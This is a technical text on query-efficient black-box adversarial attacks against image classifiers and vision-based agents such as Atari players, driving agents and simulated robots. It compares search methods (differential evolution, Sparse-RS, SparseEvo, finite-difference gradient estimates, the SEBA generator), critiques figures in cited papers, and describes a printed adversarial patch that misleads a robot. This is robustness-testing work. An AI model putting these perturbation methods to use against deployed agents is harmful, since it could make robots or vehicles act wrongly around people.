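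How to divide queries between frames depends on the purpose. Roith and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on AlexNet with 1,000 ImageNet images and up to 40,000 queries per image. Differential evolution fooled the network on 15.4% of them, close to the 16.04% that Su and colleagues had found. Half the successful searches needed no more than 785 queries. With a limit of 785, the attack would therefore have fooled the network on about 7.7% of the images, using at most 785,000 queries in total. The full experiment had twice as many successes but used 34.4 million queries, more than 40 times as many.

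If an agent behaves similarly, a tester who wants many examples of sensitive pixels should run short searches on many frames. To find out whether one important frame is safe, the tester should use the budget on that frame, preferably for a full scan. The two approaches can be combined by searching every frame briefly, then using the remaining queries on the frames where a wrong action would do the most harm.

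Software settings can change the budget by a large factor. In DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences, the population setting for differential evolution is a multiplier, and the greatest number of evaluations is

(generations + 1) × population setting × number of parameters

A population setting of 400 gives 2,000 candidates for one colour pixel, because the setting is multiplied by the pixel's five parameters. Counting the initial population, 100 generations then take 202,000 evaluations, five times as many as Su and colleagues allowed. Torchattacks, another library, converts its setting so that 10 gives ten candidates for one colour pixel. With its current default of ten generations, that makes 110 evaluations. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) reports the same settings in a robustness test with one to six pixels. If 0.1% of one-pixel candidates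 worked, 110 random tries would find one only 10% of the time, so surviving such a small search is weak evidence of robustness.

### Simulated annealing under a 15,000-call limit

*Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Agrawal and Manocha, 2022) compares differential evolution with simulated annealing under a fixed budget. Simulated annealing works on one candidate at a time. It always accepts a change that lowers the fitness, and in its basic form it accepts a change that raises the fitness by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T). The temperature T falls during the search, so the method explores freely at first and becomes less likely to accept increases later. The paper uses a more elaborate version of this acceptance rule.

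The attacks targeted ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 100 ImageNet images. Despite the paper's title, each attack could alter 25 pixels. It was limited to 15,000 calls to the network per image.

| Attack | Accuracy afterwards | Mean calls, successes only | Mean calls, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | | |
| Differential evolution | 72% | 829 | 11,032 |
| Simulated annealing with an initial mask | 13% | 2,189 | 3,598 |

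Over all images, differential evolution used three times as many calls as simulated annealing, but it used less than half as many when only successful attacks were counted. The likely reason, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that differential evolution succeeded only on the easier images, which needed few calls. Simulated annealing also succeeded on harder images, which raised its average for successful attacks.

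Averaging query counts over successes only can make a better method look worse, even if it is never slower. Suppose method A succeeds on 10 of 100 frames, using 50 queries on each. Method B succeeds on the same 10 frames with the same number of queries, and on another 40 using 1,000 queries each. B's average over successes is 810 queries, compared with 50 for A. If each failed frame counts as the full limit of 2,000 queries, the average over all frames is 1,405 for B and 1,805 for A.

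The table also contains a second bias. The mean of 11,032 is what results if differential evolution succeeded on 28 images and used all 15,000 calls on the other 72:

(28 × 829 + 72 × 15,000) / 100 = 11,032

But the network had already misclassified 17 images before the attack, so only 11 of the 28 can be real successes, or 13% of the 83 images it had classified correctly. Those 17 images probably also lowered the average of 829. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) avoids this problem by counting only attacks on correctly classified images. For an agent, the tester can compare the action after the change with the agent's original action, so no frame starts as a success.

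The paper's figures for simulated annealing are inconsistent. With the initial mask, accuracy after the attack is 13% in the main table but 11% in a second table, and the mean of 3,598 calls fits 11%. With a random start, the second table reports 13% accuracy and a mean of 4,096 calls, but 13% would imply a mean of about 3,564. The claimed benefit of the mask is a difference of two images out of 100, which would be too small to rely on even if the tables agreed.

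Zhou and colleagues made the mask with StrAttack (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *Structured Adversarial Attack*), which uses gradients of the network's loss, although they describe it as a black-box method. A tester without access to the target network's weights therefore could not make the mask this way for that network. The random-start version needs no gradients and did almost as well, so the advantage of simulated annealing doesn't depend on the mask.

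It is harder to judge how fair the comparison was to differential evolution. Zhou and colleagues used the version in Torchattacks but don't state its settings. With the current defaults, a 25-pixel search has 125 candidates and stops after about 1,375 evaluations, less than a tenth of the limit. Their averages suggest that the search ran longer. The defaults may have been different in 2022, since piwheels' *torchattacks* page lists five releases after that April's version.

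Even with the full 15,000 calls, searching for 25 colour pixels is hard for differential evolution. The search has 125 parameters, for which Storn and Price's rule gives 625 to 1,250 candidates, and the budget would then allow only 11 to 23 generations. The current Torchattacks code also uses no crossover, so every trial moves all 25 pixels and can't improve one alone. The gap between the two methods is far too large to be chance, but it may come partly from these choices. It is weak evidence about a one-pixel search, which has only three or five parameters.

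### Reporting query counts

The average over all images has a weakness too, because it depends on the limit. If Zhou and colleagues had allowed 30,000 calls and differential evolution had found nothing more, its average would have risen from 11,032 to 21,832. A curve avoids this problem. For each number of queries q, the tester plots

S(q) = (frames where the search succeeded within q queries) / (all frames searched)

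Readers can then see the success rate at any budget up to the limit. They can also recover the average over all frames for any limit B, which equals the area between the curve and 100%:

average queries = Σ (1 − S(q)), summed from q = 0 to B − 1

A curve that is still rising at the query limit suggests that a larger budget would find more. If two methods' curves cross, the methods suit different budgets. In the AlexNet experiment by Roith and colleagues, the simplest method altered a single candidate at random, mostly in small steps with occasional large jumps. It succeeded on only 5.9% of images, but its successes took a median of 18 queries, compared with 785 for differential evolution. It had therefore succeeded on about 3% of all the images by 18 queries, and may well have been ahead of differential evolution at that point, although it finished far behind.

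The number of queries needed also varies widely between images, which a single average doesn't show. *Square Attack* (2019) reports a mean below 140 queries and a median below 20 for a method that makes small changes to the image. A few difficult images accounted for much of the total. A budget set at the mean would be too large for most images and too small for the difficult ones.

The query count also depends on when a search stops. Su and colleagues report an average of 25,600 evaluations on AlexNet, while Roith and colleagues report 3,871 for successful searches, with nearly the same success rate. One likely reason is that Su and colleagues stopped only when the probability of the true class fell below 5%, which can happen long after the label has changed. To make counts comparable, the tester should record the first query at which the action changes, even if the search continues. Each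 image in a batch counts as a separate query. The total should also include queries used to choose the settings or check for success.

A success rate is hard to interpret without the query budget. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists success rates of 42% to 71% for differential evolution on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, about 40% for genetic algorithms on CIFAR-10, and 26% to 50% for another evolutionary method on traffic signs and handwritten digits. The comparison gives no query counts, and the networks and images differ, so these figures can't show which optimiser is better. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2021) argue that success rates are comparable only when the attackers have the same access and face the same limits. For agents, the methods also have to be tested on the same frames.

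## Choosing a more query-efficient search than differential evolution

Differential evolution uses each query result only to decide whether a trial candidate replaces its target. It also does arithmetic on pixel coordinates, although the point halfway between two sensitive pixels is usually not especially sensitive. Several methods that need fewer queries avoid one of these weaknesses, either by recording which pixels helped or by swapping pixels in and out of a set without doing arithmetic on their positions. For perturbations that may change the whole image, other methods estimate the gradient, which a black-box tester cannot access directly.

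The few-pixel methods below come from research on image classifiers. To use one on an agent with a short list of actions, the tester treats each action as a class and minimises −D, the original action's lead over the highest-scoring alternative. This takes little new code, but the best method for photographs may not be the best for game screens.

### Ranking single pixels and combining them

CornerSearch, the method from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, needs action scores. On a greyscale frame it works as follows:

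1. Turn each pixel black and then white, one change at a time, and record the scores. Stop if any change alters the action.
2. For each alternative action, rank the changes by how close they bring that action to overtaking the original one. Make one further ranking by D, which counts whichever alternative comes closest.
3. Draw k changes from the top N of a ranking, starting with k = 2, apply them together and query the agent.
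4. Repeat step 3 a set number of times for each ranking, then raise k by one.

The draws favour the top of the list. The probability of drawing the change at rank i is

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the first change in the list has a 1.99% chance of being drawn and the last has a 0.01% chance. The top half of the list receives 75% of the draws.

Step 1 is the black-and-white scan from the previous section, so a tester who has already run it can skip to the combinations. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), a paper on testing classifiers against few-pixel changes, sets N to 100 and the number of draws to 3,000. An agent with four actions has four rankings, so 3,000 draws from each would take 12,000 queries for every value of k. No draw depends on the result of an earlier one, so the tester can submit them in large batches.

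CornerSearch's weak point is its assumption that changes which help separately also help together. Two adjacent white pixels might look like a ball to the agent when neither does alone. CornerSearch would find that pair only by luck, since each pixel could rank low on its own.

### Random search over sets of pixels

Sparse-RS skips the scan. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, designed it for testers who can read scores and have a limited number of queries:

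1. Choose k pixels at random and set each to a random extreme colour.
2. Replace a fraction α of them with new random pixels, also in random extreme colours.
3. Keep the new set if it lowers the fitness, and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Repeat, reducing α as the search goes on.

Suppose four pixels give D = −0.40 and α is 0.5. The search replaces two of them and gets −0.31, so it keeps the new set. The next replacement gives −0.45, so the search undoes it. A useful pixel can stay in the set while the search tries different pixels alongside it. The order of the pixels doesn't matter, which avoids a problem differential evolution has when searching for several pixels.

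Croce and colleagues tested the method on two ImageNet classifiers with a limit of 50 pixels. The black-box methods in the table had 10,000 queries per image. The figures are error rates after the attack and include images the networks had already misclassified.

| Method | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | Scores | 30.3% | 29.0% |
| JSMA with estimated gradients | Scores | 49.6% | 44.8% |
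| Projected gradient descent, estimated gradients | Scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, true gradients | Weights | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |

CornerSearch reached 82.0% and 72.0%, even with 600,000 queries per image. It was run on 100 images instead of 500 because of the computation required. Sparse-RS even beat the method that had access to the gradients. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how many pixels can change, because each pixel is either changed or not, while gradient methods are designed for quantities that vary smoothly.

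Fifty pixels are 0.1% of these images, equivalent to seven pixels in an Atari frame. The results are therefore some evidence about searches for several pixels, but they don't carry over to searches for one. With k = 1, step 2 always replaces the only pixel, so only the best score is kept from one query to the next. This makes Sparse-RS an ordinary random search, which is slightly worse than scanning the pixels in random order.

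Current tests that combine several attacks, including the one in *Sparse-PGD*, still use Sparse-RS as their black-box attack. But in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), Sparse-RS failed on 35% to 61% of the images when the networks had been trained to resist few-pixel changes. The paper attributes this to Sparse-RS picking pixels without using the gradient, which is slow when the gradient contains useful information. The paper's own method also accepts or rejects random swaps, but it uses the gradient to propose them, so a black-box tester can't use it.

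### Keeping a record of useful pixels

Sparse-RS keeps no information about the pixels in a swap it rejects. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) adds a record of how each pixel has performed. It also creates one random image at the start, in which every colour value is either 0 or 1. A perturbed pixel always takes its colour from that image, so the search only has to decide which pixels to copy.

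For each pixel, the method counts the times n that the pixel was part of the set under test, and the times a that removing it made the fitness worse. It then prefers to keep pixels with a high value of

(a + z) / (n + z)

where z is a small constant, such as 0.01, that prevents division by zero. Suppose two pixels have each taken part in 20 tests. Removing the first made things worse four times, which gives it a value of 0.20. Removing the second never did, which gives it 0.0005, so the search is much more likely to replace the second. The full method treats these values as evidence in a Bayesian model and draws the pixels to keep from the resulting probabilities. When it adds new pixels, it favours places where the random image differs strongly from the original.

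Vo and colleagues report that their method, BruSLeAttack, outperforms Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries. They focused mainly on forcing a particular wrong label on large images, where Sparse-RS still needs a large query budget. Later papers, including *GreedyPixel* (2025) and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), still treat BruSLeAttack as the method to beat. *Random Logit Scaling*, a study of defences, lets it alter 10 or 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 300 on ImageNet.

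With very few pixels, fixing the colours in advance becomes a disadvantage. On a greyscale frame, each pixel in the random image is either black or white. If a pixel changes the agent's action only when it is white, there is a 50% chance that the search can't find it. A second run with black and white swapped would cover the other colour for each pixel. With 30 pixels this hardly matters, because many different sets of pixels are likely to work.

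### When the agent reveals only its action

All the methods so far need scores to rank failed candidates. SparseEvo, from *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022), needs only the chosen action, because it starts with a successful change and then reduces the number of pixels changed. It uses the image under test and a second image that the classifier puts in a different class. Each candidate is a list with a 0 or 1 for each pixel, where 1 means "copy this pixel from the second image". Copying every pixel is certain to change the label, and the search then tries to change it by copying fewer.

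In each round, SparseEvo combines the best candidate with two random ones, then changes a random share of the remaining 1s in the list to 0. The result replaces the worst member of the population if it is better. The first step, called binary differential recombination, adapts differential evolution to yes-or-no choices. Among candidates that still produce the new label, those with fewer copied pixels have better fitness, so the number of pixels guides the search even though the scores are hidden.

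In one example from the SparseEvo paper, copying 78 of 50,176 pixels was enough to make a classifier mistake a traffic light for a street sign. In the paper's experiments, SparseEvo needed significantly fewer queries than Pointwise, an earlier label-only method that removes changes greedily.

For an agent, the second image can be a stored frame on which it chose a different action. Two frames of Pong may differ only in the positions of the ball and bats, so the starting perturbation is already small. The tester should check the pixels that still differ when the search ends. If they form a ball in a new position, the agent has responded sensibly to a changed picture, and the search hasn't exposed a quirk.

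*RLGPA* (2026) also shrinks a perturbation that already works, using only the top label. It does not compare its query counts with those of Sparse-RS, BruSLeAttack or the one-pixel attack, because a full set of scores contains more information than a label. The same applies to agents, where a search that uses only actions and needs 5,000 queries may be making better use of its queries than one that uses scores and needs 1,000.

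### Learning where to look

Another approach is to train a model that proposes pixels. Song, Ko and Jung (2025), in *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*, use a small neural network that looks at the image and outputs probability distributions over positions and colours. The method, called RFPAR, draws a few pixels from these distributions, queries the target and calculates a reward r. The reward is the fall in the correct class's probability, plus 1 if the label changes. The network's weights θ then move so that successful proposals become more likely:

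θ ← θ + η r ∇ log p(proposal)

Here η is the step size. The gradient is that of the tester's own proposing network, so the target remains a black box. When the best reward stops improving, RFPAR resets the network and starts again from the best perturbed image so far. The number of altered pixels grows with each restart.

Song and colleagues compare RFPAR with one-pixel differential evolution on six ImageNet classifiers, and RFPAR succeeds far more often. But the differential evolution search altered only 15 colour values (five pixels) per image, while RFPAR altered 138 to 213 on average (equivalent to 46 to 71 pixels), so the comparison can't show which search is better at finding pixels. The researchers also tested RFPAR on object detectors and, according to *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), have since extended it to segmentation,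 in which a network labels every pixel.

The one-pixel attack in Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen's *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) searches a list of every combination of position and extreme colour, and learns how to order it. Software generates short conditions that move settings up or down the list after each failure, then selects the conditions that need the fewest queries on a set of training images. If any setting works, the search will find one, and on an Atari frame it would never take more than the 14,112 queries of a full scan. The method looks well suited to games, because frames from one game resemble each other much more than photographs do, but the published tests were on classifiers.

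### Small changes across the image

Methods for finding small-change perturbations differ more from differential evolution, because they can change every number in the input. An Atari input has 28,224 numbers, so Storn and Price's rule would require a population of at least 141,120.

SimBA is probably the simplest alternative. As Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021), in *EvoBA*, describe it, the method goes through the pixels in random order, shifts each by a fixed amount, and keeps the shift if it lowers the probability of the correct class. In symbols, for a random position i,

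s ← s + εeᵢ or s − εeᵢ, if either lowers the fitness

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. If the search visits each number only once, no number changes by more than ε. SimBA needs a score for the original action and nothing else. But each step changes a single number by a small amount, so progress can be slow, and each step has to wait for the previous answer.

Square Attack changes a whole block at a time. Mahmood and Rathbun give its steps for the small-change limit:

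1. Shift the image by +ε or −ε in vertical stripes one pixel wide, with random signs.
2. Pick a square at a random place and set its shift to +ε or −ε, with a random sign for each colour channel.
3. Keep the square if it lowers the fitness. Repeat.

Classifiers built from convolutional layers, which process an image in small patches, are particularly sensitive to squares, and many image-based agents use the same kind of layer. In an Atari input, the four stacked frames replace the colour channels, so a square could be brighter in one frame and darker in the next. SimBA and Square Attack were baselines in SEBA's tests on simulated robots.

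Differential evolution can also search for small changes if its candidates contain only signs. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (a different Lin from the frame-selection study), fill each candidate with +1s and −1s, one for every number in the image. The mutant is

v = sign(a + F(b − c))

In this formula, the scale factor F matters only in whether it is below, equal to or above 0.5. Where b and c agree, the mutant copies a. Where they differ, F(b − c) is 2F or −2F, which can reverse a's sign only if F is above 0.5. Every mutant is therefore an exact copy of a when F is below 0.5, and all values above 0.5 give the same mutants. At exactly 0.5, the usual starting value, the formula gives zeros in some places, which leave those numbers unchanged.

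### Estimating the gradient

If the tester can estimate how the fitness responds to each number in the input, a single step can change all of them in a harmful direction. The plain method is finite differences. For each number i, the tester raises it slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and calculates

gᵢ = [L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

where L is the fitness and δ the size of the test change. This takes two queries per number. For an Atari input, the cost is 2 × 28,224 = 56,448 queries per frame. At 0.4 milliseconds each, that is 23 seconds per frame, or about 3.4 hours for a Breakout game of 535 frames.

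If the agent accepts only whole brightness levels, δ must be at least 1/255, or rounding will remove the change. Raw scores are again safer than softmax probabilities, which can hide the small differences this method depends on.

ZOO, an early attack on classifiers, estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time in this way. NES uses random directions instead. The tester draws R random vectors u₁, …, u_R from a normal distribution, adds each to the image in turn, and averages:

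g = (1/R) Σⱼ [L(s + μuⱼ) − L(s)] / μ × uⱼ

Here μ is the size of the test step. Mahmood and Rathbun give this form for a related attack, and it takes R + 1 queries. With R = 100, that is 101 queries instead of 56,448, but the estimate is much rougher. If L is close to linear over such small steps, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

√(R / (R + d))

where d is the number of inputs. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect direction, and 0 a useless one. For 100 directions and 28,224 inputs it is about 0.06, and reaching 0.5 would take roughly 9,400 directions. Rough estimates can still work, because an attack takes many steps and the errors partly cancel. They are a poor guide to single pixels, though, since most of the apparent differences between pixels are noise.

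Gradients are also poorly suited to a few-pixel search because they measure the effect of making a pixel slightly brighter, while the tester wants to know the effect of turning it white. In the comparison by Croce and colleagues, both attacks that used estimated gradients did far worse than Sparse-RS with the same pixel and query budgets.

### Sampled finite differences on agents

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested gradient estimates directly on agents. They reduced the cost by assuming that the pixels with large gradients lie close together:

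1. Pick k positions at random and estimate the gradient at each with two queries.
2. Keep the positions where the gradient is at least θ in size.
3. Estimate the gradient at the neighbours of those positions, skipping any already done.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, and treat every remaining gradient as zero.

Pan and colleagues proved that this finds more large gradients than random sampling if

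p₁ < 1 − P

where P is the share of all positions with a large gradient. Roughly, p₁ is the chance that the neighbour of such a position has a small one. If 10% of positions matter, the method helps as long as fewer than 90% of their neighbours are unimportant. That is an undemanding condition. They also showed that the total error in the estimate is at most

S C δ² + (d − S)θ

when the search finds all S positions with large gradients, where C is a constant. The second term comes from the positions it skipped. A higher θ saves queries, but each skipped position can add up to θ to the error.

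The main test used a deep Q-network that drove in the TORCS simulator from camera images. The attack's loss pushed the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value. The table shows the total reward over the first 500 frames when the attack perturbed each frame separately.

| Method | Queries per frame | Reward, ε = 0.05 | Reward, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 571.4 | 571.4 |
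| Gradient from the agent's own weights | none | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Gradient from a separately trained agent | none | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Plain finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Sampled, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| Sampled, 20 rounds | about 2,040 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
| Sampled, 40 rounds | about 3,500 | 43.2 | 18.9 |

With the looser limit, 10 rounds did nearly as much damage as plain finite differences with 9% of the queries. With the tighter limit, 10 rounds left the agent with 39% of its normal reward, and the search needed a quarter of the full number of queries to bring the reward down to 43.2. A rough gradient seems to be enough when each pixel can change a lot. The third row shows that a tester who can train a second agent on the same task can do much of this damage without querying the target.

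The 14,112 queries are two for each position in an 84 by 84 image. But according to the 2019 preprint of the same title by Xiao, Peng and colleagues, the TORCS network takes 12 layers of input. The estimate must therefore have treated the layers together or covered only one of them. Estimating every input value separately would have taken 169,344 queries per frame.

A black-and-white scan also takes 14,112 queries. With that many, the tester can either use finite differences to estimate the gradient at every position or use the scan to check whether turning any single pixel black or white changes the action. The scan is better for finding sensitive pixels, while finite differences are better when the perturbation may be small and spread over the whole frame.

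Pan and colleagues saved more queries by reusing one perturbation. From the first 60 frames, they picked the 12 in which the agent's action values varied most, averaged the estimated gradients, and applied one fixed perturbation to all later frames. With 100 rounds of sampling per frame and ε = 0.05, the reward fell to 28.7. This takes about 71,000 queries in total, while plain finite differences on each of 500 frames would take 7.1 million. The choice of frames mattered. With plain finite differences, the 12 frames with the most varied values gave a reward of 30.3, and the 12 with the least varied gave 302.5. This supports the earlier advice to concentrate on moments when the agent has a strong preference.

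Reusing one perturbation worked less well in some other games. In Pong, with ε = 0.005, reuse lowered the score over 500 frames from 6 to −9, while a separate perturbation for each frame lowered it to −13. In the racing game Enduro, reuse lowered the score from 43 to 27, while separate perturbations lowered it to 2. The view of the road in Enduro may change too much for one perturbation to work across frames.

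They also used the sampled method to design a printed patch for a small robot that steers by camera. Placed in front of the robot, the patch caused the chosen wrong action from 50% of the viewing angles, close to the 55% for a patch designed with the network's weights. At other positions the figure was between 29% and 38%. These results don't include a patch with a random pattern, so some of the effect could come from blocking the view.

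Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023; a different Zhang from the earlier studies) also used gradient estimates on driving agents, in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*. They estimated gradients from random directions and used only the signs of the estimates. The attack reduced the agents' rewards by 60% or more. The agents' inputs were the positions and speeds of nearby cars, far fewer numbers than an image contains. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as the first to use this type of optimisation against deep reinforcement learning, but the preprint by Xiao and colleagues had already done so in 2019.

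### Searching a coarser description

The tester can also reduce the number of parameters before the search begins. A 7 by 7 grid divides an 84 by 84 frame into blocks of 12 by 12 pixels. If the search chooses one brightness change per block, it sets 49 numbers instead of 7,056, and even plain finite differences take only 98 queries. But the search can no longer identify individual sensitive pixels.

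CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a strong method for problems of this size. It draws candidates from a normal distribution with mean m, then moves the mean towards the best of them:

m ← Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the candidate in i-th place and the weights wᵢ are larger for better candidates. It also adjusts the spread of the distribution in every direction, so it learns which parameters should change together. For 49 numbers it has to learn 1,225 variances and covariances, but for a full Atari input it would be 398 million. In their 2022 paper, Vo and colleagues add that CMA-ES needs candidates made of real numbers, which suits changes to the whole image but not the choice of a few pixels. With one pixel encoded as column, row and brightness, it has few enough parameters, but a normal distribution has only one centre. If there are sensitive pixels in two distant places,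 CMA-ES will settle on one of them.

Bayesian optimisation makes the most of each query. It fits a statistical model to all the results so far, which predicts the fitness μ(x) of an untested candidate and the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction. One common rule is to test next the candidate with the lowest value of

μ(x) − κσ(x)

where a larger κ favours candidates the model knows little about. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) found it practical for attacks on large images when combined with upsampling, which means searching over a small grid and enlarging the result. In its standard form, the calculation grows with the cube of the number of queries. It makes little sense when a query takes 0.4 milliseconds, but it could be worthwhile when each one requires several episodes. The model assumes that similar candidates have similar fitness, which is reasonable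 for a coarse grid and doubtful for the position of one pixel.

### Where differential evolution still has a case

There are few fair comparisons between differential evolution and the newer few-pixel methods. The tests by Croce and colleagues allowed 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, and the comparison by Song and colleagues gave the methods different numbers of pixels. Simulated annealing easily beat differential evolution in the study by Zhou and colleagues, which gave both methods 25 pixels and the same query limit. Some recent papers match their limits more carefully. For example, *STROKE* (2026), which covers small parts of the image with simple shapes, compares methods at the same altered area and query limit. These results leave open how the methods compare with one or two pixels, where differential evolution has the fewest parameters to set.

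Differential evolution is likely to perform worse than Sparse-RS as the number of pixels grows, because each pixel adds parameters and the order in which the pixels are listed starts to matter. Sparse-RS has neither problem and is also simpler, with one setting to choose besides the number of pixels and queries.

Differential evolution's best remaining advantage is that the tester can submit a whole generation at once. Suppose the agent runs on a remote server that accepts batches of 400 images and answers each batch in 10 milliseconds. Differential evolution can test 40,400 candidates in about one second. Sparse-RS has to wait for each answer before choosing its next candidate, so 10,000 queries on a single frame take 100 seconds. The advantage disappears if the tester has 400 frames to search, because each batch can then include one Sparse-RS query for every frame.

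EvoBA, by Ilie and colleagues, is a simpler search that also works in batches. It picks a few pixels at random, makes several copies of the image with different random values at those pixels, and builds the next generation from the best copy. The altered pixels accumulate until the label changes or the search reaches its limit. EvoBA needs only the top class and its probability, and it is a reasonable choice when the number of altered pixels doesn't have to be very small.

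Differential evolution can also handle a rugged fitness function, one that jumps between neighbouring candidates, because it doesn't use local slopes. Lin, Xu and colleagues give this as one reason for using it, and its tolerance of noise as another. Ruggedness is a good reason to choose it over gradient estimation, but not over Sparse-RS or CornerSearch, which don't use slopes either. Its tolerance of noise is doubtful, given how badly it did on the noisy test function described earlier. It is still a sensible choice when returns are noisy and there are few parameters, as in the robot-joint attacks, if the tester can average over many episodes.

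Of the methods in this section, finite differences have the most direct evidence on vision-based agents. Zhang, Azad and colleagues tested sign-based estimates on agents with other sensors. The original studies tested CornerSearch, Sparse-RS, SparseEvo, BruSLeAttack and EvoBA on classifiers, and RFPAR on classifiers and detectors. Before applying one of these methods to an agent, a tester should compare it with random search on a few frames, using the same pixels and the same number of queries.

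| What the tester can read | Perturbation | Budget | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action scores or action | One grey pixel | 14,112 queries per frame or more | Full black-and-white scan |
| Action scores | One pixel | Less than a full scan | Scan in random order, or differential evolution if neighbouring pixels have similar effects |
| Action scores | Two or three pixels, scan already done | Several thousand more queries per frame | CornerSearch |
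| Action scores | About four pixels or more | Hundreds to 10,000 queries per frame | Sparse-RS, or BruSLeAttack for dozens of pixels |
| Chosen action only | Several pixels | Thousands of queries per frame | SparseEvo, starting from a frame with a different action |
| Action scores | Small changes, one frame | Hundreds to thousands of queries | Square Attack |
| Action scores | Small changes, reused on many frames | 1,200 to 6,000 queries for each frame sampled | Sampled finite differences |
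| Return only | A few parameters | Hundreds of episodes | Bayesian optimisation |
| Return only | A few parameters | Many thousands of episodes, run in parallel | Differential evolution |

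## Lowering the cost for robots and navigation agents

Anyone testing a physical robot faces the same time limit as an attacker in a live game, because they can't pause the robot mid-step. To avoid a new search for every camera image, the tester can either train a neural network in advance to produce a perturbation for any image, or search for the settings of a single pattern that covers the camera for a whole episode.

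### Training a perturbation generator

SEBA, which Huang and colleagues designed for agents that see through images, takes the first approach. It trains a critic, which estimates the agent's return under perturbation, a generator, which turns each image into a perturbation, and a learned simulator, which predicts the next image and reward. Training works as follows:

1. Record real play and train the simulator on it.
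2. Hold the generator fixed, perturb the images with it, and let the agent act on them. Train the critic on the rewards that follow.
3. Hold the critic fixed and adjust the generator so that the critic's estimates fall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 rounds, with 5,000 steps of each per round.

In step 3, the generator minimises the average of

λQ(s′, a) − log D(s′)

where s′ is the perturbed image, a the action the agent takes on seeing it, and Q(s′, a) the critic's estimate of the return. D(s′) comes from a fourth network, which judges how likely it is that the image is unaltered. The first term lowers the return and the second discourages visible changes. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1 and let every number in the image change by up to 8/255. (A later equation in the paper gives the Q term a minus sign, which would train the generator to help the agent and must be a misprint.) The gradient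 in step 3 comes from the tester's own critic, so the tester never needs the agent's weights.

When a critic scores perturbed images, the search may find images that look like bad situations to the critic but don't change the agent's action. SEBA reduces this risk by training the critic on what happened after the agent saw perturbed images. When Huang and colleagues trained the critic on clean images instead, the attack was weaker on all five robot tasks. On Walker Walk, for example, the attacked agent's return was 118, compared with 36 when the critic was trained on perturbed images.

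The table compares SEBA with two per-image searches from the previous section, Square and SimBA, under the same limit on each pixel.

| | No attack | Square | SimBA | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, Cheetah Run | 859 | 183 | 52 | 1.6 |
| Return, Walker Walk | 944 | 752 | 69 | 36 |
| Return, Walker Run | 718 | 258 | 33 | 17 |
| Return, Reacher Hard | 871 | 871 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Return, Hopper Stand | 850 | 652 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
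| Policy queries per attacked step | | 202 | 400 | 0 |
| Policy queries in training | | 0 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Environment steps in training | | 0 | 0 | 160,000 |

SEBA did the most damage on every task, but SimBA also cut the return to 7% of normal or less. More importantly, SEBA, unlike SimBA, makes all its queries before the attack starts, so it can keep up with a moving robot.

### When the training pays off

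SEBA's training takes as many policy queries as SimBA uses in

800,000 / 400 = 2,000 attacked steps

The figure for Square is about 3,960. An episode of these tasks normally lasts 1,000 simulator steps, so SEBA overtakes SimBA after two episodes, or after a few more if the agent holds each action for several steps.

This calculation leaves out environment steps. SimBA needs only the steps it attacks, while SEBA first needs 160,000. A real robot running at 20 steps a second would take more than two hours to complete these, and it would fail at its task for much of that time.

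The learned simulator reduces the number of real steps by adding four imagined steps to each one. The 160,000 real steps therefore become 800,000 steps in total, which matches the number of policy queries. The simulator doesn't reduce policy queries, because the agent still has to choose an action for each imagined image. Without the simulator, the attack was about as strong but took 800,000 real steps, or 11 hours on the same robot.

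The break-even point applies to one agent on one task. The generator learns from one agent's behaviour, so a developer who retrains the agent may have to train the generator again. SimBA would need 40,000 queries to check each new version over 100 steps, a twentieth of the number SEBA needs for training. A generator makes more sense for long tests of a finished agent.

SEBA was less effective on Atari games, where it used half as many queries and environment steps in training. It cut the score of a Rainbow agent, a later version of the DQN, from 34 to 10 in Freeway and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. In Pong, the agent still won, but by 3 points instead of 21. The gradient-based method of Sun, Zheng and colleagues made the same agent lose by 21. The Atari tests didn't include SimBA or Square, so they give no break-even point for games.

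A tester can also train the generator to cause a particular movement. Huang and colleagues chose one part of the robot's action, such as the command to one joint, and tried to keep it within a tenth of its full range. SEBA succeeded on 91% to 99% of steps, depending on the task, compared with 37% to 77% for a standard attack that uses the agent's gradients. The paper doesn't report how often the action fell within that tenth without an attack, so part of the success may be the agent's normal behaviour.

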